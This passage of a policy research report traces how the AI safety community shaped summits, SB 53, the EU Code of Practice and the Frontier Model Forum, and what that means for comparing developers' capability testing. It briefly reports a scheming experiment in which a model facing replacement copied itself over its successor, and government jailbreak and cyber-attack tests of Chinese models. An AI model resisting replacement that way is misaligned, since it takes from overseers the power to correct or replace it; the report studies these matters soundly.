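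Horizon's director replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy denied playing an active part in choosing or placing fellows, and a spokesperson for one of the senators, Martin Heinrich, said that the senator decided his own policy. All three would probably have said this whether or not it was true. The director's claim is complicated by a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

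Politico shows that the AI safety community had very good access in Washington, and its account of Alstott's proposal includes specific policy content. It gives much less evidence of results, since placing a fellow in a Senate office does not change what Meta tests unless it leads to further action. Politico also claims that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it offers little support for this, and the taskforce's own list of advisers fits the claim poorly.

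### What else moved governments

The rival account is that governments reacted to ChatGPT and would have done so whoever was advising them. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call the chatbot's release in November 2022 a watershed for British policy. They work at GovAI, which is close to the AI safety community if not part of it, so they had no obvious reason to play down the community's role.

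The summits and safety institutes had other causes too, because governments had their own reasons to care about powerful AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed an international summit in London, although it wanted to discuss ethics and thought fears about superintelligent machines were out of proportion. In 2021 an American commission led by a former chief executive of Google warned that the United States was unprepared to compete or defend itself in an age of AI. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT appeared.

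In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government still held in a policy paper that it would be premature to regulate foundation models. It then set up a taskforce with £100 million and a brief that included "sovereign capabilities", partly because ministers wanted British industry to keep up. By June, the government had refocused the taskforce on safety and announced a safety summit. ChatGPT's release alone had not prompted this change by March, so something else probably contributed.

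Between those dates the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Hogarth signed, calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both look like the community's work, but OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, had resigned from Google to speak about the risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

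Those three executives run the strongly tied developers, so the community may have influenced the companies, which then influenced Sunak. But the executives also had commercial reasons to want a say in how governments regulated them. If their visit persuaded Sunak, the community deserves some credit for the summit, but an evaluator would be wrong to trace that credit through the taskforce's staff, most of whom arrived later.

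The community probably affected what governments asked for more than whether they asked for anything. Without it, Britain would probably still have set up some kind of AI body in 2023, and quite possibly hosted a summit, but it is less likely that either would have focused so heavily on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

### What governments asked developers to do

Before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* was one of the replies. Such a request reaches developers with both strong and weak ties to the AI safety community, but they can meet it just by describing what they do.

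The summit went a little further. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* lists an agreement that governments would test AI models and developers would submit them, a permanent AI Safety Institute to replace the taskforce, and a series of later summits. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that the British process heavily influenced both, so whatever influence the community had on a small team in London may have reached the American and Japanese institutes too. None of the three institutes had regulatory powers, so they could offer to test a model but could not make a developer hand it over.

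In Seoul in May 2024, governments asked for specific promises about severe risks. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to do the following:

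- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it had been adequately reduced, and monitor how close its models came to them;
- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

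This is very close to the policy ARC Evals had proposed eight months earlier. Ritchie and colleagues write that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind inspired the commitments, and Anthropic had credited ARC Evals with the idea behind its own framework. So there is a documented path from a community nonprofit, through the strongly tied developers, to a text that Meta, Amazon and Mistral signed. Governments asked everyone else to do what the strongly tied developers were already doing, which directly contaminates the comparison between the two groups.

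The promises are voluntary, however, and a company may change its approach if it explains why. They also apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer several months behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing about its current models.

A signature is also weak evidence that governments changed anything, because companies prefer to sign what they already intend to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. The pledge is a more plausible cause of the frameworks at companies such as Naver and G42, because they had been less involved in these debates and now had a public deadline.

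MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also joined the pledge just before the French summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, dates the addition to 7 February 2025. Because these companies signed nine months late and only days before a summit, they were probably responding to the summit in some way, though they may have been more interested in publicity than in the policy itself.

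### The Chinese commitments

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the Seoul text directly inspired the pledge. If so, the community's influence reached even DeepSeek, the developer that looks most like an untreated case.

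Singer's main evidence is the similar wording of the two texts. Both promise red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws), openness about what models can and can't do, and organisational structures to keep advanced systems secure, and some of the language is identical. He adds that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some of the companies probably knew what the commitments contained. He also notes that China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative before joining the original. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

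Shared wording can suggest a link between documents, but it can also mislead. In September 2023 the UK taskforce warned against AI companies "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same phrase in a speech the next month. He may have got it from the taskforce, but it is a stock phrase in British politics, and he could as easily have thought of it himself. Long passages of identical text about frontier models are much harder to explain as coincidence, although they could still have a common source.

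Besides its passages on thresholds, the Seoul text commits companies to a list of "current best practices", including red-teaming, public reporting of capabilities and limitations, research on societal risks, and using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. American companies had promised the White House nearly all of this in July 2023. Most of the overlaps that Singer describes concern items on the Seoul list, so the Chinese drafters might therefore have copied from Seoul, from Washington or from both.

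We learn more about the community from the differences. According to Singer, the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model reaches them, while the Chinese ones focus more on data and infrastructure security and include a provision on open-source models. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese pledge apparently kept the general good practice but left out the community's most distinctive idea, thresholds with a promise to stop, which is the part of the Seoul text that most clearly came from ARC Evals.

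The pledge has domestic origins as well as a foreign model. China's industry ministry oversees the think tank that announced it and guides the industry alliance behind it. In 2019 and 2020 that alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which Singer regards as a basis for later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies are used to pledges like this, and they have strong reasons to sign whatever the ministry supports. DeepSeek's signature is decent evidence that ideas from the summits reached the company in a diluted form, but not much evidence that it tests for anything as a result.

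### Governments testing weakly tied developers' models

In 2025 and 2026 governments began testing Chinese models themselves. The main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports CAISI's first large comparison, made in September 2025 between three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Under a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had released that model after signing the Chinese commitments. CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

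Z.ai is a better test of the summits because it signed the Seoul text under its old name. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) when it appeared that June. The model usually refused plainly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to write working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results of its own on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards. It may have run such tests privately, but on this evidence it did not meet the Seoul text's request that companies be open about how they assess risks.

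CAISI downloaded Z.ai's model from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need the company's help. The results show what the model can do, but not whether a government changed Z.ai's behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, described giving the British institute pre-release access and seeing it start large-scale tests immediately.

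The British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, joined CAISI in July 2026 to test Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result probably overstates the danger to a well-protected company. The institutes published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, so Moonshot had a chance to react, but the assessment contains no evidence that it did.

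An evaluator tabulating who tests for what could easily confuse a developer's own tests with tests that others run on its models. If a column records whether anyone has tested a developer's model for cyber capabilities, Z.ai and Moonshot both get a yes. If it records whether the developer has done so, Z.ai's public record doesn't support a yes. Only the second column measures the developer's practice. Government tests might even reduce developers' own testing, if a company sees no point in paying for tests that the US government will run for free.

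The community's part in these American tests is also doubtful. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Some of the tests measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a question that has never been a priority for people worried about catastrophe. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks before the government decided it was dangerous. An administration with these concerns would very likely have tested Chinese models even if the AI safety community had never existed.

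Competition between the US and China may also have affected the results. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and said the gap between the two countries was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap has held fairly steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British institute estimated leading Chinese models, including this one, were four to seven months behind. The estimates may differ simply because the institutes used different tests, since a lag in months depends heavily on what is measured.

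One small trace of the older route is that American officials at CAISI ran some of their tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in Inspect, a software framework that the British institute maintains. That institute had hired researchers from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety in 2023, three years before the tests. But if Inspect hadn't existed, CAISI would presumably have used something else.

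### Paris and New Delhi

Later hosts shifted the summits' focus away from safety. France renamed its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and put much more emphasis on innovation, according to Araujo and colleagues. India called the 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Araujo and colleagues had noted in 2024 that Indian discussions prioritized health, education and agriculture, while accepting that safety mattered.

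Paris still mattered for frameworks because the Seoul signatories had accepted it as their deadline. The Seoul ministers had also hoped to develop shared risk thresholds by then, according to the law firm Freshfields. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders check every developer against the same standard, but each company set its own thresholds instead.

The shift means that exposure through summits rose and then probably fell. A developer choosing its policies in late 2024 had a recent promise and an approaching deadline. One that reached the frontier in 2026 faced a summit with a broader agenda, but it could also read a dozen published frameworks that did not exist when the first companies wrote theirs. An estimate of influence that records exposure to the summits only as yes or no would treat these two developers alike.

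### The weaker link

The evidence that governments influenced developers is weaker than the evidence that the community influenced governments, at least for testing. We know which community members advised the British government, and we can follow their central idea from ARC Evals to the Seoul text. We have no comparable evidence that a developer with weak ties to the community started testing for biological or cyber risks because a government asked. For those developers, the evidence is mostly signatures and tests that governments ran on models they had downloaded.

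One could reasonably doubt the first link, that the community was needed to get governments interested, because ChatGPT, the security services and the companies' own chief executives would all have pushed governments to do something. But the case for contamination requires only that the community changed what governments asked for at the summits, not that it caused the summits, and the documents show that change fairly clearly.

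The effect of asking for a pledge probably differs a lot between companies. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu all agreed to the same text in May 2024, but only Meta had published a framework by the end of 2025, so the pledge was evidently not enough by itself. Meta may have needed the pledge, or it might have written a framework anyway because it was building models near the frontier and its largest competitors already had frameworks.

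## Tracing influence through laws and regulators

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest AI developers for failing to publish a frontier safety framework or to follow it. The European Union has had a comparable rule since August 2025, and its regulators gained the power to enforce it a year later.

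Both laws turned a voluntary practice of a few companies into a duty for them and their competitors. A developer with weak ties to the AI safety community may now publish a framework only because its lawyers say it must.

### What a duty does to the gap

By December 2025, all three strongly tied developers in the first section's table had published a framework, compared with two of the six weakly tied ones. If a law made the other four publish one too, the gap would vanish, and an evaluator who looked only at the gap would conclude that ties to the community had stopped mattering. But if the community had brought about the law, its influence on those four companies would have grown.

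If some of the four still published nothing, the remaining gap would partly reflect differences in legal compliance. Companies differ in how much business they do in Europe and how much a fine would hurt them. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. A developer may also ignore the law because it is careless about laws in general, regardless of its ties to the community.

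Laws also change what outsiders can see. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a company that tested privately in 2025 may look as though it started in 2026. In Europe, some practices may stay hidden from outsiders, because developers that follow the EU's code show their full framework to a regulator, the AI Office.

### What SB 53 requires

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer, whose revenue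 exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and comply with a framework.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as outside evaluation and the security of model weights. One of them is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

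The developer chooses its own thresholds. It can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company with very lax thresholds can therefore comply. This also makes a framework that first appeared in 2026 much weaker evidence of a company's attitude to risk than one that appeared in 2023.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

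State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, was far stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that September, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, the term in California for outside groups that campaign for a bill.

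Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of their use, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a working group to study the question, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. None of the three had made a career in the AI safety community. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built much of it into SB 53.

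Capability thresholds were added to the bill late. In early July, SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures but did not mention thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding them. It cited two documents that the working group had quoted, in which Google and OpenAI warned that their models were approaching the companies' own thresholds for cyberattacks and biological threats. The committee called such thresholds "ubiquitous" in the industry. The committee also took a $100 million revenue cutoff from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

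The law's thresholds are the best evidence that the community influenced its contents. ARC Evals proposed thresholds in 2023, the developers with strong ties to the community adopted them, and California legislators copied them from the developers. The legislators may never have heard of ARC Evals. They could have taken the idea from other industries' safety rules, but the committee said it included thresholds because AI companies already used them.

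Legislators then weakened the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. By September they had raised the revenue cutoff to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a provision in the July amendments that would have required a developer to tell the state attorney general when a model first reached one of its thresholds. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it became law on 29 September.

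### Who backed and opposed SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three organisations as its source: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project belongs to the AI safety community, while Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, does not. Encode is a youth-led group concerned with many harms from AI, and could be counted as part of the community or not.

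The September analysis lists about 54 supporters, not counting duplicate entries for Encode. Roughly a dozen clearly belong to the AI safety community, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Most of the others come from outside it, including trade unions, parents' groups, privacy campaigners and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support. Nine business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill or demanded changes.

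Counting letters is a poor measure of influence because a union federation with many voters may matter more to a legislator than a dozen small nonprofits. But the community also supplied many of the committee's reasons for acting. The September analysis quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and cites the Center's statement on extinction risk. The analysis also describes an experiment from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, in which a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. Evading human control is one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk, and legislators worried only about fraud or bias probably wouldn't have thought of it.

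The community probably affected both whether California passed SB 53 and what the law contained. Newsom set up the working group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 was largely an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Without SB 1047, neither the working group nor SB 53 would have come about in the same form or at the same time. Wiener might still have written an AI safety bill after seeing ChatGPT, but it is hard to see why it would have focused on frontier models and catastrophic risk in 2024.

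### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, sets out what signatories must do.

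Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, or uses other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release is due.

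Company policies that predate both the Code and SB 53 have the same structure. The company entries below come from the excerpts METR collected.

| Text | How it sets thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Stronger safeguards, specified for each threshold |
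| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability levels for each category of risk | No deployment at High until safeguards are adequate; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| EU Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 | Thresholds of the developer's own choosing, possibly in several tiers | Describe and apply mitigations, and follow the published framework |

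The EU Code is closer to ARC Evals' original idea than SB 53 is, because it includes the commitment to stop. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they have decided to do. An evaluator who codes both as "framework required by law" would miss the most important difference between them.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who had also sat on the UK taskforce's advisory board, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Several others were academics or policy experts without obvious links to the AI safety community, so the community was well represented but did not control the drafting.

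The chairs had to accommodate many other people. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes separate workshops for the companies that provide models. These workshops gave developers a chance to bring the text closer to their existing practices. The chairs also wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

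Influence now also runs in the other direction. METR (2025) based its template for company frameworks primarily on the EU Code and only secondarily on its survey of existing policies. If a weakly tied developer fills in the template, it is responding to both European law and a community nonprofit, and readers can't tell from the finished framework whether the law or the nonprofit led the developer to write it.

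### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are small companies to which the safety chapter probably does not apply, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely that chapter applies. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

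The AI Act binds Meta even though it refused to sign the EU code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is therefore partly a choice about how to deal with regulators, and Meta's refusal doesn't show that it tests less than the companies that signed.

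New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027. So if Mistral or Meta changed its testing in late 2025, it did so before the Commission could enforce the rules.

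### What else produced these laws

Some of the EU's rules would probably exist without the AI safety community. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, as an extension of European product-safety law. The Code still uses that law's vocabulary when it describes companies "placing" models on the market, monitoring them afterwards and recalling them if necessary. European regulators treat medical devices in much the same way. Risk tiers and acceptance criteria are also ordinary tools of risk management, so somebody drafting a code for dangerous technology could have written Measure 4.1 without reading any AI company's policy.

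However, the rules for general-purpose models were added later, and legislators left most of their content to the Code. Product-safety law explains why Europe regulated AI and why companies must assess risks before release, but it does much less to explain why those risks include a model escaping its developer's control. In Europe, the community probably contributed to the content of the rules, whereas in California it may have determined whether there was a law at all.

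California's politicians had aims of their own. SB 53 also started the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which serves industrial policy more than safety. The working group drew lessons from tobacco companies that had hidden the dangers of smoking and from energy companies' internal climate research, and legislators can learn those lessons without help from the AI safety community. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him on the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

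Companies also lobbied for rules that matched what they already did. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Another letter of support called the duties minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily. Complying with such a law costs Anthropic little and may cost a competitor without a safety framework more, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to support it whether or not it cared about catastrophic risk. For the same reason, the law should have changed developers with weak ties to the safety community more than those with strong ties.

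Anthropic also argued that, without a law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If that is right, SB 53 could have a large effect on Anthropic or OpenAI just by preventing such cuts. An evaluator comparing their testing before and after January 2026 would then find no change and wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

The trade groups' main objection to SB 53 also matters for the comparison. They complained that the bill covered large companies but not small ones that could build equally dangerous models, citing DeepSeek as an example. They were trying to change the bill, and the legislature had reasons to spare start-ups, but they were right about coverage. California does not require a developer with revenue below the law's threshold to publish a framework, however capable its model is.

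### When the duties began

New York followed California with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required a safety framework, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. As more states act, it becomes harder to tell which law a company is responding to.

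| Type of developer | First duty | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Places a new model with systemic risk on the EU market | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, through the Code or by other means |
| Has only older models with systemic risk on the EU market | Enforceable from 2 August 2027 | The same |
| Frontier developer in California with revenue of $500 million or less | 1 January 2026 | Publish a short report on each model and report critical incidents |
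| Frontier developer in California with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Also publish and follow a framework with capability thresholds |
| Developer that the RAISE Act covers | 1 January 2027 | Follow New York's rules on frameworks and incidents |
| Below the compute thresholds, with no model designated as having systemic risk | 2 August 2025, for new general-purpose models on the EU market | Follow the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules, with no duty to assess systemic risks |

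The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) confirms that the main Californian duties were in force by July 2026. Other parts start in 2027, when the state will begin publishing anonymised summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports. These summaries will give evaluators evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to announce, but evaluators can't use them to compare developers because they won't name companies.

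The dates help separate the effects of California's SB 53 from earlier influence. Meta and xAI had published frameworks by December 2025, before the law required any, so it cannot have compelled them. It could still have encouraged them, because companies often prepare for a law months before it takes effect. xAI signed the EU's safety chapter in the summer of 2025, so anything it published after that may be partly due to the EU. For the weakly tied developers, the period clearly free of legal pressure ended well before the first legal duty began.

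## Tracing influence through the Frontier Model Forum and enterprise customers

Companies can also learn about dangerous capability testing from competitors or customers, without government involvement. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI models. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's director listed the same six members in his 2026 testimony to Congress (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

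At the Forum, the three developers with strong ties to the AI safety community meet with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have fewer ties to it. However, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Meta's staff could have learned how to test for biological risk from Anthropic's staff at a Forum workshop.

### From one company's practice to a shared document

The strongly tied developers had already taken capability thresholds from ARC Evals when the Frontier Model Forum began to collect its members' practices. The Forum interviewed safety experts at its member companies and held workshops with them for *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024. That November it published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide to what a framework should contain, and described it as a "preliminary consensus among member firms".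 A manager at Amazon or Microsoft who had to write a framework could now start from a document that their own company had helped agree on, which is easier to defend internally than a copy of a competitor's policy.

The guide covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing against them, reducing the risks, and making sure the company follows its own rules. It keeps a softer form of ARC Evals' most demanding idea, that a developer should stop if it can't make a model safe enough. The Forum's version covers further development and "public deployment" but does not mention use inside the company, which ARC Evals had also wanted to rule out.

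The Forum named the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and advice from experts as sources for the guide, and in the footnotes it credited METR, formerly ARC Evals, with early thinking on the subject. METR now lists the guide as a resource for companies on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer that follows the guide could have found it through the community, the Forum or both.

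Later documents deal with the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods, which a developer might use in order of increasing effort:

- Compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, that may be enough.
- Test for "bottleneck" skills, which experts think stand between an ordinary person and serious harm. Guiding a novice through laboratory work is one example.
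- Simulate much of an attack. Novices attempt a stand-in for its main steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, one of the benchmarks that the Forum described as commonly used, came partly from the Center for AI Safety, so the report passes on some of the community's tests as well as its general approach. The Forum drew mainly on its members' practices but intended the report as a "field-wide perspective", so a description of what six companies do can start to become a standard for everyone else. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) then announced an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) announced one on cyber thresholds.

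These documents don't bind anyone. The Forum's report on capability assessments accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be equally valid. The most obvious way for the Forum to enforce a norm would be through its membership conditions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. If the Forum applied these conditions strictly, they would give companies a reason to test. But Amazon and Meta joined before either had published a frontier safety framework, so the Forum either accepted something looser from them or tightened its rules later.

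### Whether members changed their practice

The Forum's record looks impressive at first sight. On METR's list, all six members have published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 companies that made the Seoul pledge. The timing is also consistent with the Forum having influenced its members. In its November 2024 guide, the Forum wrote that only a handful of companies had published frameworks, and it gave examples from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic. By the time it introduced its technical reports in April 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all published theirs.

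However, the Seoul pledge also explains this timing, because it set the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline. Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI published frameworks too, without belonging to the Forum. Companies could get the underlying idea elsewhere, for instance from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance. Members also have more reason than non-members such as IBM and Samsung to worry about what their models can do, because the Forum admits only companies able to build or deploy frontier models at scale.

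The Forum's influence overlapped with that of the summits. The Forum matched the parts of its guide to the numbered Seoul commitments, so it was partly helping its members do what they had just promised governments. The Seoul summit probably had more influence on whether and when Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published a framework, while the Forum had more influence on what they put in it.

There is also some evidence that the Forum did not prompt Meta to start testing. In December 2024 the Forum listed publicly known evaluations of biological risk, including a controlled study that Meta reported with its Llama 3 model. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, a month before it joined the Forum. Meta may already have been preparing its application, but it is simpler to suppose that it had other reasons to test and that the Forum at most changed how it did so. The list also includes work by SecureBio,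 RAND and the British institute, so Meta's staff could have learned from it about tests developed outside the industry.

More may have passed between members in private. In March 2025 the Forum announced that they had all signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, as set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
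- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or get into it without permission;
- "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour.

By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle questions with both harmless and dangerous uses.

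An unpublished test could move from Anthropic to Meta this way and leave outsiders nothing to trace, so public documents will tend to understate the Forum's influence on its members. Under the original agreement, non-members such as Mistral and DeepSeek got only the published material, but the Forum said in 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies. Before treating a non-member as unexposed, an evaluator should ask whether it took part in that sharing.

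### Community ideas and company interests

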